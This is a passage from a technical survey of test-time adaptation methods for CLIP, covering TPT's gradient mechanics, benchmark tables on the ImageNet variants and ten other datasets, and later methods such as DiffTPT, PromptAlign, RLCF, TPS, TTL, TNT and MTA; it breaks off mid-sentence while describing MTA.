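$$\Phi_{ic} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ic}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\, p_{ic}\left(\log \bar{p}_c - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik} \log \bar{p}_k\right)$$

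The bracket is positive for classes with a high probability in the average prediction and negative for those with a low one. The factor $p_{ic}$ makes the push small for any class whose probability is near zero in the view's own prediction. A view that gives one class a probability of exactly 100% produces no push.

The next stage carries these pushes to the text vectors and through the text encoder to the prompt:

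$$-\nabla_u L = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\partial t_c}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top} \sum_{i \in S}\Phi_{ic}\, v_i$$

The inner sum is a weighted combination of the kept views' image vectors. It gives the direction in which the text vector of class c would have to move to lower the loss. The derivative $\partial t_c/\partial u$ describes how that text vector changes with each number in the prompt, and the outer sum adds the contributions of all K classes. These contributions can conflict because all the classes share one prompt, so a change that moves the text vector for "dog" in the desired direction also moves the one for "cat", perhaps in the wrong direction.

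AdamW then turns the gradient into a step. It normally scales each parameter's step by running averages of earlier gradients, but TPT restarts it for every image, so there are no earlier gradients. In that case the step depends only on the sign of each component:

$$u_{\text{new}} \approx u - 0.005\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_u L)$$

Each of the 2,048 numbers moves up or down by about 0.005, whether its gradient is large or small. The whole step is $0.005\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.226$ long, roughly a quarter of the length of one word's vector according to Sukumar and Thayasiyam. The prompt therefore changes as much for an image whose views barely conflict as for one whose views conflict sharply.

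### A worked example with four views

Suppose there are three classes and four views, and the method keeps the best two:

| View | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.01 | no |
| Crop 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.52 | yes |
| Crop 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.69 | yes |
| Crop 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 | no |

The prediction for crop 3 has an entropy close to 1.10, the maximum for three classes, and the crop may not contain the animal. The prediction for the original image is nearly as uncertain, with cat slightly ahead of dog. The average over the two kept crops is (0.15, 0.80, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.61. Averaging all four views instead would give about (0.29, 0.58, 0.14), with an entropy of 0.95.

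For the dog score on crop 1, the formula for Φ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.85 \times \big(\ln 0.80 - (0.10\ln 0.15 + 0.85\ln 0.80 + 0.05\ln 0.05)\big) \approx 0.13$$

The full set of pushes is:

| View | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1 | −0.07 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| Crop 2 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.06 |
| Sum | −0.19 | +0.31 | −0.12 |

Both crops push the score for dog up and the scores for the other two classes down. Crop 2 has a larger effect because its prediction is less certain. The text vector for "a photo of a dog" should move toward the two crops in feature space, and the vectors for the other two sentences should move away.

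The original image has no direct influence on this step, but its prediction changes because it uses the same text vectors. Its image vector probably resembles those of the crops, since they show parts of the same picture, so its dog score should rise relative to its cat score. To overtake cat, dog has to gain more than ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.118 in score, or about 0.0012 in cosine similarity. The pushes alone don't determine whether it gains that much, because the result also depends on the text encoder and on how similar the original is to the crops. The table shows what happens if the original's scores move by one fifth or two fifths of the summed pushes:

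| Original image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 45.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | cat |
| Scores move by one fifth | 43.1% | 42.3% | 14.6% | cat |
| Scores move by two fifths | 41.2% | 44.7% | 14.1% | dog |

In the middle row, tuning moves the prediction for the original toward dog without changing the answer. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) also points out that TPT's objective, lowering entropy on the views, can leave the prediction for the original inconsistent with the predictions for the views. A score may even move in the opposite direction to its push. Sukumar and Thayasiyam compared the pushes with the actual changes in CLIP's scores after a step and found that the signs agreed in 61.5% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

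The average probability of dog across the two crops is already 80%, so a method that used this average would have predicted dog without any tuning. As with MEMO, the tuning step does harm if the confident views are wrong, for instance if the picture shows a cat.

### Why tune the prompt

Shu and colleagues leave the encoders unchanged mainly because fine-tuning can damage what CLIP learned in training. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models became specialized in one kind of image and lost robustness on others. A prompt is part of the input, so tuning it does not alter CLIP's learned features. They also think of the tuned prompt as context for a particular image, which helps retrieve the relevant part of what CLIP learned.

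They tested this choice by separately tuning the whole model, the text encoder, the image encoder and the prompt. The setup followed MEMO, with AugMix views and no confidence selection. For each option, they searched over learning rates and numbers of steps and reported the best result. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain and tuning the image encoder gave the worst result, which is consistent with the argument about damaged features.

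This supports tuning the prompt over the three alternatives, but the experiment used only the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose image encoder is a convolutional network. Picking the best settings for each group also requires labels, so the comparison shows what each group can achieve with well-chosen settings. It doesn't cover smaller targets, such as the text vectors, which later methods adjust directly.

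Tuning the prompt also has a practical advantage, because the 64 views need only a forward pass through the image encoder. Tuning that encoder would also require a backward pass for every view in the loss.

### Accuracy on the ImageNet variants

These are the ViT-B/16 results from the main comparison, which covers ImageNet and its four variants. CoOp and CoCoOp learned their prompts from labelled ImageNet images, and the row "80 templates" combines the hand-written prompts that Radford and colleagues published with CLIP.

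| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7% | 47.9% | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| 80 templates | 68.3% | 49.9% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| CoOp | 71.5% | 49.7% | 64.2% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 59.3% |
| CoCoOp | 71.0% | 50.6% | 64.1% | 76.2% | 48.8% | 59.9% |
| TPT | 69.0% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 60.8% |
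| TPT, starting from CoOp's prompt | 73.6% | 58.0% | 66.8% | 77.3% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| TPT, starting from CoCoOp's prompt | 71.1% | 58.5% | 64.9% | 78.7% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

On average, TPT gains 3.6 points over zero-shot CLIP and beats both methods that learned from labelled images. Nearly half of the average gain comes from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises by 6.9 points. On the other three variants, it rises by 1.9 to 3.1 points.

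The 80 templates, which also need no labels, are a stronger baseline than the single fixed template. TPT beats them by 1.4 points on average, and this lead comes from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. The templates do slightly better than TPT on the artworks of ImageNet-R and on the sketches.

TPT can start from any prompt, including a learned one. Starting from CoOp's prompt adds 3.5 points to CoOp's average over the variants. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, TPT on top of CoOp averaged 45.8%, compared with 43.3% for an ordinary ensemble that combines the predictions of CoOp and CoCoOp.

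TPT's results vary little with the random seed. Over three runs, it averaged 60.7% on the four variants, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. The ImageNet-A result varied more, with a mean of 54.5% and a standard deviation of 0.26 points. The implementation made a larger difference than the seed. Huang and colleagues later measured 52.1% on ImageNet-A and an average of 59.9%.

TPT adapts without labels, but Shu and colleagues used labels to choose its settings. They chose the settings for these experiments on the ImageNet validation images, the same images used for the ImageNet column. This should inflate that column very little, because they fit only a few settings to 50,000 images. They did not use the four variants to choose the settings.

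### Accuracy on the ten other datasets

On the ten datasets with other classes, TPT used AugMix views and again took one step. Shu and colleagues used the same settings for all ten, chosen by average accuracy on separate labelled validation images.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | 80 templates | CoCoOp | TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 67.4% | 67.0% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| DTD | 44.3% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
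| OxfordPets | 88.3% | 86.9% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| StanfordCars | 65.5% | 66.1% | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| UCF101 | 65.1% | 65.2% | 68.4% | 68.0% |
| Caltech101 | 93.4% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Food101 | 83.7% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| SUN397 | 62.6% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 65.5% |
| FGVCAircraft | 23.7% | 23.2% | 22.3% | 24.8% |
| EuroSAT | 42.0% | 50.4% | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Average | 63.6% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 65.1% |

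TPT's average gain over zero-shot CLIP is 1.5 points, less than half its gain on the ImageNet variants. It scores higher than the fixed template on nine datasets and half a point lower on pets. On satellite images, it scores well below the 80 templates.

In this table TPT is half a point ahead of CoCoOp. When Shu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds, CoCoOp came out ahead, with an average of 65.2% to TPT's 64.7%, and TPT fell slightly below zero-shot CLIP on aircraft as well as pets. They fairly conclude that TPT performs on par with CoCoOp, which is still a good result for a method that learns from one unlabelled image. But TPT's three-seed average is also practically equal to that of the 80 templates, so on these datasets TPT has no clear advantage over better hand-written prompts.

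TPT does have an advantage over prompts learned on a narrow dataset. Using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Shu and colleagues trained CoOp and CoCoOp on each of the ten datasets and tested the resulting prompts on the others. Each of these prompts did worse on average than the fixed template, while TPT improved on the template on all ten datasets.

### The effect of selection, views and steps

Shu and colleagues ran most of their ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, on the ResNet-50 version. They also tried using the views without tuning, either by averaging the predictions or by choosing the class predicted for the most views.

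| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 21.8% | 51.4% | 56.2% | 33.4% | 40.7% |
| Average of the views, no tuning | 22.7% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 29.5% | 38.9% |
| Majority vote, no tuning | 25.7% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 32.3% | 41.6% |
| TPT without confidence selection | 23.7% | 53.7% | 57.5% | 34.3% | 42.3% |
| TPT | 26.7% | 54.7% | 59.1% | 35.1% | 43.9% |

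Confidence selection accounts for half of TPT's 3.2-point gain. It helps most on ImageNet-A, where it adds three points. Shu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the views, since CLIP often spreads its prediction over many classes when a crop misses the object. They tried cutoffs from 10% to 70%, and the strictest, 10%, gave the best average.

The filter also works outside TPT. Adding it to MEMO on an ordinary ResNet-50, with the same 10% cutoff, raised average accuracy on the four variants from 33.7% to 34.7%.

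Shu and colleagues take the weak results of averaging and voting as evidence that augmented images are hard to use well. But the comparison is uneven, because TPT filters its views and the two baselines, as described, use every view. Without the filter, TPT leads the majority vote by only 0.7 points on average, and on ImageNet-A the vote is two points better. A fair test of the gradient step would compare TPT with an average or a vote over the same filtered views, as later studies did.

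TPT's accuracy rises with the number of augmented views and levels off at around 64. With eight views it already beats zero-shot CLIP by more than two points, so TPT can also be run with less compute.

A second tuning step added about 0.4 points, and Shu and colleagues saw no significant gain from further steps. Huang and colleagues later measured slow improvement up to 20 steps on ViT-B/16. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so one step remains the default.

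### Learning from labelled example images

Shu and colleagues also applied TPT to Bongard-HOI, a reasoning task about human-object interactions (HOI). Each test instance contains two sets of example images and one query image. The positive examples all show the same interaction, such as a person riding a bike, and the negative examples show people doing something else with the same kind of object. The model must decide whether the query shows the interaction from the positive set, without being given the names of the action or the object.

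CLIP needs class names, and this task has none. TPT therefore learns two artificial ones, a vector $c_1$ for "yes" and a vector $c_0$ for "no", along with the prompt u. All of them start as random numbers. If the instance has M example images $x_j$ with labels $y_j$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative), the objective is

$$\min_{u,\,c_0,\,c_1}\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p(y_j \mid x_j;\, u, c_0, c_1)$$

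This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning from labels. TPT takes 64 AdamW steps on the examples, again with a learning rate of 0.005. It then classifies the query and resets the tuned parameters before the next instance.

The benchmark has four test splits, depending on whether the action and the object also occur in its training data. TPT used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and none of that training data. The results for the other methods come from the benchmark's creators:

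| Method | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest split |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional classifier | 49.9% | 49.8–50.0% |
| Meta-learning baseline, given the true object locations | 58.3% | 57.0–58.8% |
| HOITrans, a detector of human-object interactions | 62.5% | 59.5–64.4% |
| TPT | 66.6% | 65.5–68.5% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. TPT beats HOITrans, the best earlier method, by 4.1 points, even though HOITrans had been trained on all the interactions in the test splits.

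Shu and colleagues still call this zero-shot. They argue that the example images are an essential part of the test instance, that TPT was not trained on other tasks of this kind, and that it does not use the query's label. The argument holds if one instance means the query together with its examples. The setting is then still single-instance, because nothing carries over from one instance to the next.

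But the example images come with labels, and TPT learns from them directly, so the experiment isn't test-time adaptation as defined here, which uses only unlabelled data. It is closer to CoOp, except that the learning starts over for each question. It also doesn't use augmented views, entropy or confidence selection. The result shows that a prompt can learn a visual concept from a few labelled examples, but it is not evidence about whether entropy is a useful objective when there are no labels.

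### The costs

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that TPT needs a backward pass for every test image and uses more memory than ordinary classification. They measured 0.25 seconds per image for TPT, compared with 0.10 for a fixed prompt or CoOp and 0.11 for CoCoOp.

Shu and colleagues attribute the extra memory to the 64 views, but their analysis of the running time suggests that the text encoder matters more. The image encoder needs no backward pass, so the views add little memory. The text encoder needs one, and it has to process a separate sentence for every class. In the instructions for their code, *Test-Time Prompt Tuning (TPT) for zero-shot generalization in Vision-Language Models*, they accordingly ask for a graphics card with more than 16 GB of memory for the test sets with 1,000 classes, while 16 GB is enough for those with up to a few hundred.

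TPT needs no training phase, whereas CoOp took 12,500 training iterations and CoCoOp 800,000. But those methods train only once, while TPT runs a backward pass for every test image. It takes 0.15 seconds longer per image than a fixed prompt, which adds about two hours over the 50,000 ImageNet test images.

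## 2023–2025: Other views, other objectives and other parameters to tune

Most methods that followed TPT kept its outline but replaced either the views, the objective or the parameters that the gradient step updates. Each replacement was meant to fix a perceived weakness in TPT.

Several of these methods also use resources TPT doesn't, such as a second model, labelled ImageNet images or text written by a language model. They still qualify as single-instance adaptation as long as nothing carries over from one test image to the next. But outside information can raise accuracy on its own, so the proper baseline for such a method uses the same information without adaptation.

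### Views from a diffusion model

All crops of a picture show the same object against the same background. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Data Augmentation with Diffusions for Effective Test-time Prompt Tuning*, argued that the prompt overfits when the views vary so little. They also questioned selecting views by confidence, because the model can still misclassify a low-entropy view.

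Their method, DiffTPT, makes additional views with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture, normally guided by an encoded text. The correct text is unknown at test time, so DiffTPT supplies CLIP's encoding of the test image instead:

$$x_n = G(f(x),\, \varepsilon_n)$$

Here f is CLIP's image encoder, G is the generator and $\varepsilon_n$ is fresh random noise. Each draw of noise gives a new picture that should show the same kind of thing as the test image. Some don't, so DiffTPT keeps only the 80% of generated pictures with the highest cosine similarity to the test image. It also filters by entropy, with a looser cutoff than TPT's (30% instead of 10%). It combines 63 generated pictures and the original with 64 ordinary views and takes four gradient steps on the prompt.

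The abstract reports an average improvement of 5.13% over TPT. This matches the relative gain with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants rose from 43.5% to 45.7%, or 2.2 percentage points. With ViT-B/16, it rose from 59.6% to 60.5%. Feng and colleagues tested on random samples of 1,000 images, so the ViT-B/16 gain amounts to about 40 images out of 4,000. On the ten other datasets, ResNet-50 gained 2.9 points on average, but two thirds of that came from satellite images, where accuracy rose from 22.2% to 41.0%.

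Some of the gain may come from the extra steps. Going from one step to four raised DiffTPT's accuracy on the ten datasets from 56.6% to 58.8%. Feng and colleagues report that TPT itself did best with one step, but Imam, Hanif and colleagues (2025) found in *Noise is an Efficient Learner for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* that three steps raised TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 54.3% to 57.9%.

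DiffTPT still backpropagates through the text encoder, so it saves no computation there, and generating images is slow. Ten test images took 36 minutes with standard Stable Diffusion, compared with six seconds for TPT. The method keeps nothing from earlier test images, but it draws on what the generator learned from its own training images. The generator's only information about the test image is CLIP's image vector. If that vector already represents a wolf as a husky, the generated images may well show huskies, and the similarity filter would be unlikely to reject them. *Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, adds generated text and replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small trainable module.

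### Matching the statistics of ImageNet

Entropy measures how certain a prediction is, not how far an image lies from the training data. *Align Your Prompts* (Hassan, Gani and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced PromptAlign, which adds a second loss that measures this distance directly.

A transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector, called a token, and updates the tokens layer by layer. At every layer l of the image encoder, PromptAlign computes the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the tokens over all 64 views. It compares them with the same statistics for ImageNet, $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$, which Hassan and colleagues computed in advance:

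$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\Big(\lVert \mu_l-\hat\mu_l\rVert_1 + \lVert \sigma_l^2-\hat\sigma_l^2\rVert_1\Big), \qquad L = L_{\text{entropy}} + 100\,L_{\text{align}}$$

M is the number of layers, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. ImageNet substitutes for CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not released.

A text prompt has no influence on image tokens, so PromptAlign needs learnable vectors in the image encoder too. It uses an existing design, MaPLe, which puts prompts in both encoders. The gradient then has to pass through both. PromptAlign also starts from MaPLe prompts already trained on 16 labelled images for each ImageNet class, and the results show how much this training contributes:

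| Version | Average of the four ImageNet variants | Average of the ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| MaPLe prompts, no adaptation | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| MaPLe prompts, tuned with TPT's entropy loss | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| PromptAlign | 63.6% | 66.9% |

Labelled training accounts for about half of the gain over zero-shot CLIP on the ImageNet variants and about four fifths on the other datasets. The alignment loss adds 1.2 points on the ImageNet variants and 0.4 on the others. Used alone, it left accuracy on ImageNet-A unchanged at 50.9%, while the entropy loss alone raised it to 58.1% and the two together to 59.4%. Hassan and colleagues explain that alignment does not help to tell classes apart and works only as a constraint on the entropy step.

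Two later papers point to PromptAlign's dependence on ImageNet. Imam, Gani and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization*, ran PromptAlign without the trained prompts, and its average on the ImageNet variants fell to 52.7%, below zero-shot CLIP. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, observed that alignment works well on these variants but helps little, or does harm, on datasets that look different.

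### A reward in place of entropy

*Test-Time Adaptation with CLIP Reward for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces reinforcement learning with CLIP feedback (RLCF), which uses a second CLIP model to score the answers to avoid reinforcing confident mistakes.

RLCF selects confident views as TPT does. For each one it takes the few classes that the classifier considers most probable, and a reward model, by default the larger CLIP version ViT-L/14, scores how well each class sentence t fits the view v:

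$$s(t,v) = 2.5\,\max(\cos(t,v),\,0), \qquad R(t,v) = s(t,v) - \bar{s}(v)$$

The score s is never negative, so using it alone as the reward would encourage every candidate. Subtracting the candidates' average score, $\bar{s}$, makes the reward negative for those below it.

Suppose the classifier gives a crop 85% dog, 10% cat and 5% fox, and the reward model's cosine similarities are 0.22 for dog, 0.28 for cat and 0.19 for fox. Multiplying these by 2.5 gives scores of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.475. Subtracting their average, 0.575, gives rewards of −0.025 for dog, +0.125 for cat and −0.10 for fox. RLCF therefore lowers the probability of dog slightly and raises that of cat, whereas minimizing entropy would have raised dog further.

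The update follows REINFORCE, a standard algorithm of reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters θ along

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\big[R(t,v)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(t\mid v;\theta)\big]$$

RLCF uses the reward only as a number, so the large model needs a forward pass but no backward pass. The gradient passes through whichever encoder of the small model RLCF is tuning.

One could also train the small model to imitate the large one's predictions, which is called distillation. Zhao and colleagues object that the large model is sometimes wrong where the small one is right. If the small model's top three classes are dog, horse and tree, and the large one's first choice is cat, distillation pushes the small model toward cat. RLCF cannot reward cat because it isn't among the three candidates. The drawback is that RLCF also cannot reward the correct class if it is missing from the candidates.

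With prompt tuning, RLCF averages 68.3% on the ImageNet variants, 7.5 points above TPT. The reward model averages 70.0% when used directly as a classifier without any adaptation, so anyone able to run RLCF could get higher average accuracy by classifying with this larger model. The small adapted model is more accurate than the reward model on ImageNet-V2 (69.8% against 67.8%), so it does more than imitate the reward model, but it is less accurate on the other three variants.

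Imam, Hanif and colleagues separated the effect of RLCF's reward from that of the reward model's size by rerunning RLCF with a reward model the same size as the classifier. With one gradient step, RLCF averaged 60.2%, against 60.5% for TPT. With three steps on ImageNet-A, RLCF reached 57.3% and TPT 57.9%. RLCF's large gain therefore depends on the larger model, and the reward formula alone gives no advantage over entropy when the prompt is tuned. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) supports this reading. It reports a method that beat RLCF by 0.36 points after adopting the same reward, and attributes the result to feedback from a larger model.

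RLCF normally resets after every image. An optional variant keeps a running average of the tuned parameters and periodically makes it the new starting point, which turns RLCF into a streaming method. *GRPO-TTA* (2026) tunes the visual side of the model with a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization.

### Correcting the predictions before sharpening them

Song and colleagues give examples of the error that RLCF is meant to prevent. In one, CLIP correctly identifies a petunia with 40% confidence, but after TPT's step it answers garden phlox with 91% confidence. They describe two biases in prompt tuning. The objective lowers entropy whether or not the prediction is right, and prompts tuned on wrong predictions can then move the text features away from the image features they should match.

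Their method, doubly debiased prompt tuning, keeps entropy as its loss but first corrects the predictions with a memory. For each class, the memory stores up to three image vectors from earlier test images, preferring those with the lowest entropy. The class labels come from CLIP's own predictions. If $k_c$ is the average of the vectors stored for class c, a new image with vector v receives an addition to its score for that class:

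$$\lambda\,\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,(1 - v\cdot k_c)\big)$$

where λ and γ are constants. A flower that resembles the stored petunias thus gets a higher score for petunia. Two more entropy terms follow. One is computed on an average of the views that gives more weight to views resembling the others, and the other on similarities between image and text features from before and after tuning.

The memory makes this a streaming method, even though its loss and views come from TPT. It uses class descriptions written by GPT-4. It averages 65.3% on the ImageNet variants, compared with 64.6% without any of the three new components. The components help more on the ten other datasets, where they raise the average from 67.1% to 68.9%. The memory accounts for 1.2 of those 1.9 points, so most of the improvement there comes from earlier test images, which a single-instance method doesn't have.

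### Shifting the text features directly

TPT changes the prompt only in order to change the text vectors, and has to send a gradient through the whole text encoder to do it. In *Just Shift It*, Sui, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) asked why one should not change the vectors themselves. Their method, test-time prototype shifting (TPS), computes the text vector $t_c$ of every class once and stores it. For each test image it learns a shift $s_c$ per class, starting from zero:

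$$t'_c = \frac{t_c + s_c}{\lVert t_c + s_c\rVert}$$

The views, confidence selection and marginal entropy are the same as in TPT, and so is the single step. But TPS needs only the first part of TPT's gradient, the desired direction for each text vector, which comes from the same pushes $\Phi_{ic}$ on the scores:

$$-\nabla_{s_c}L \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i\in S}\Phi_{ic}\,v_i$$

The normalization also removes the component along $t_c$. TPS needs no backward pass through either encoder. Each class moves independently, which avoids the conflicts that arise when classes share a prompt. TPS tunes far more numbers than TPT (512,000 instead of 2,048 on ImageNet), but each takes little computation to update. In Sui and colleagues' measurements, TPS ran more than ten times as fast as TPT and used less than a tenth of the memory.

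Their headline accuracy is 64.2% on the ImageNet variants, 3.3 points above TPT. It includes better text, however, since they averaged CLIP's hand-written templates with descriptions from GPT-4. Their ablation shows what the shift adds to each kind of text:

| Text | ImageNet variants, no shift | ImageNet variants, TPS | Ten other datasets, no shift | Ten other datasets, TPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
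| "a photo of a [class]" | 57.2% | 61.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| 80 templates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 descriptions | 58.3% | 62.5% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Templates and descriptions | 59.9% | 64.2% | 65.9% | 67.0% |

The shift adds more than four points on the ImageNet variants and about one point on the other datasets, whichever text is used. With the plain template, which is the like-for-like comparison, TPS is 0.8 points ahead of TPT on the variants and 0.7 points behind on the other datasets. It roughly matches TPT's accuracy with a small fraction of the computing resources. TPS can easily benefit from the better text because it accepts any stored vector, but when Sui and colleagues appended the descriptions to TPT's prompt, TPT's average fell by two points.

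Learning both a scale and a shift for each number gave the same accuracy as learning only a shift. When an additional trainable layer computed both, accuracy fell to 0.3%.

### Low-rank changes to the image encoder

Text tuning leaves the image features as they are, although the distribution shift is in the images. Imam, Gani and colleagues therefore tune the image encoder in their method, TTL (test-time low-rank adaptation). It borrows LoRA, a technique for adapting large language models cheaply. For a weight matrix W and an input h, LoRA computes

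$$\tilde{h} = Wh + \gamma\,BAh$$

with W fixed and only the narrow matrices B and A trainable. In an encoder of this size W has 768 rows and 768 columns, about 590,000 numbers, while B and A at rank 16 have fewer than 25,000 between them. TTL adds such pairs to two of the attention matrices in layers 10 to 12, the last three. The gradient has to pass through those three layers for every view, but not through the nine below them or the text encoder.

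TTL also changes the loss. It discards no views and weights each by its confidence. If $H_i$ is the entropy of view i, as the description of the method implies, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,0.4-H_i}\,H_i$$

A view with an entropy of 0.5 gets about 4.5 times the weight of a view with an entropy of 2. The loss is a weighted mean of the views' entropies, so unlike TPT's loss, it has no term for disagreement between views.

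An ablation on the ten other datasets separates the two changes:

| Tuned part | TPT's entropy loss | Weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 64.0% | 64.9% |
| Low-rank matrices in the image encoder | 64.5% | 65.4% |

The loss contributes 0.9 points and the low-rank matrices 0.5, and the two gains are additive. On the ImageNet variants, TTL averages 62.8%, 2.1 points above TPT. Imam, Gani and colleagues claim a gain of 7.5 points over zero-shot CLIP, but their CLIP figures are identical to those of Feng and colleagues, who measured them on samples of 1,000 images. Against the usual baseline of 57.2%, the gain is 5.6 points.

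TTL succeeded by tuning the image encoder, which Shu and colleagues had found to be the worst part of CLIP to tune. They tuned a whole convolutional encoder on unfiltered AugMix views, whereas TTL changes a few weights in a transformer, uses crops and gives uncertain views little influence. The number of weights cannot fully explain the different results, because tuning the entire image encoder can also work. When Imam, Hanif and colleagues did this to ViT-B/16 using RLCF with a reward model of the same size, it averaged 62.4%, two points more than RLCF with prompt tuning. Tuning few parameters is not sufficient either, since prompts inserted into the image encoder without prior training did worse than zero-shot CLIP in the experiments with TTL. The finding by Shu and colleagues therefore applies to one encoder and one procedure, and no experiment has yet isolated which difference matters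 most.

### Noise added to the image

Imam, Hanif and colleagues tune the image and leave both encoders and the prompt unchanged. Their test-time noise tuning (TNT) adds the same learnable pattern ξ to every view, with one number for each color value of each pixel, about 150,000 in all. Each number stays within 1/255 of zero, a single brightness level, so the change is practically invisible. Adversarial attacks use the same technique to make a classifier fail.

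The loss adds a second term to the marginal entropy of the selected views. It is the sum of the distances between their image vectors:

$$L = \alpha\,H(\bar p) + \beta \sum_{i\neq j} \lVert f(x_i+\xi) - f(x_j+\xi)\rVert_2$$

The step then moves every number in ξ by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers L. Since the noise enters before the first layer, the gradient has to pass through the whole image encoder, but not the text encoder. Computing it requires access to the weights. Imam, Hanif and colleagues say the method preserves a black-box assumption, but this is true only in the sense that the weights stay fixed.

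TNT averages 62.6% accuracy on the ImageNet variants with the hand-written prompt, against 60.5% for TPT. Its headline figure of 64.6% comes from using a CoOp prompt trained on labelled ImageNet images. On the ten other datasets, TNT with the hand-written prompt performs about the same as TPT (64.1% against 64.2%).

The noise explains only part of this. On ImageNet-A, noise tuned with entropy alone did about as well as prompt tuning, and adding the distance term improved on that. Two changes to the final prediction added five more points. TNT lowers the temperature from 0.01 to 0.007, which Imam, Hanif and colleagues credit with three points, and averages the confident views instead of classifying only the original, which adds two. The three-point gain is puzzling because changing the temperature cannot alter which class ranks first in a single prediction.

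### What the gains owe to outside information

The table lists each method's gain over TPT and the information it uses beyond CLIP, the class names and the test image. The accuracies are averages over the four ImageNet variants with ViT-B/16. Each pair of accuracies comes from the method's own paper, so only the differences within a row are comparable.

| Method | Gradient passes through | Additional information | TPT | Method |
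|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffTPT | text encoder | a diffusion model | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| PromptAlign | both encoders | labelled ImageNet images and ImageNet statistics | 62.3% (same trained prompts) | 63.6% |
| RLCF, prompt tuning | text encoder | a larger CLIP model | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| Doubly debiased prompt tuning | neither encoder | earlier test images, GPT-4 descriptions | 60.8% | 65.3% |
| TPS, plain template | neither encoder | none | 60.8% | 61.6% |
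| TTL | last three layers of the image encoder | none | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| TNT, hand-written prompt | image encoder | none | 60.5% | 62.6% |

The methods that use no additional information beat TPT by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Two methods, RLCF and doubly debiased prompt tuning, gain much more. However, RLCF scores below its own reward model, and doubly debiased prompt tuning has most of its advantage even without its new components.

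Test-time adaptation can reasonably use outside information. An operator who has a list of classes can ask a language model to describe them once, with little computation, and use the descriptions for every image. A diffusion model or a large reward model, however, has to run again for each image. Zhao and colleagues also mention a 2023 method that uses CLIP to retrieve relevant data from a large external dataset and adjusts the decision boundary with it. Such a method can reset after every image and still rely on thousands of other images, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much the model can learn from a single test image.

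## 2024–2026: Combining the views without a gradient step

In the worked example for TPT, the average prediction over the confident crops favored dog before any tuning. If the views already contain the answer, a method can combine them directly and skip the gradient step. Two methods from 2024 do this. MTA combines the views' image features, and ZERO takes a vote among the views' predictions.

### MTA: the densest point among the views

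The simplest way to combine image features is to average the 64 image vectors and compare the result with the class sentences. But a crop that misses the object has a vector far from the rest, which skews the average. In *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) therefore look for the mode, the point around which the vectors lie most densely. Vectors from crops that show the object should cluster together, away from the scattered vectors of failed crops.

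The classic algorithm for finding a mode is mean-shift. It starts at some point, averages all the vectors with more weight on the nearby ones, moves to that average and repeats until it stops moving. MTA (MeanShift for Test-time Augmentation) adds a weight $y_i$ for each view. The weights are positive and add up to one. If $v_i$ is the image vector of view i and m is the mode, MTA minimizes

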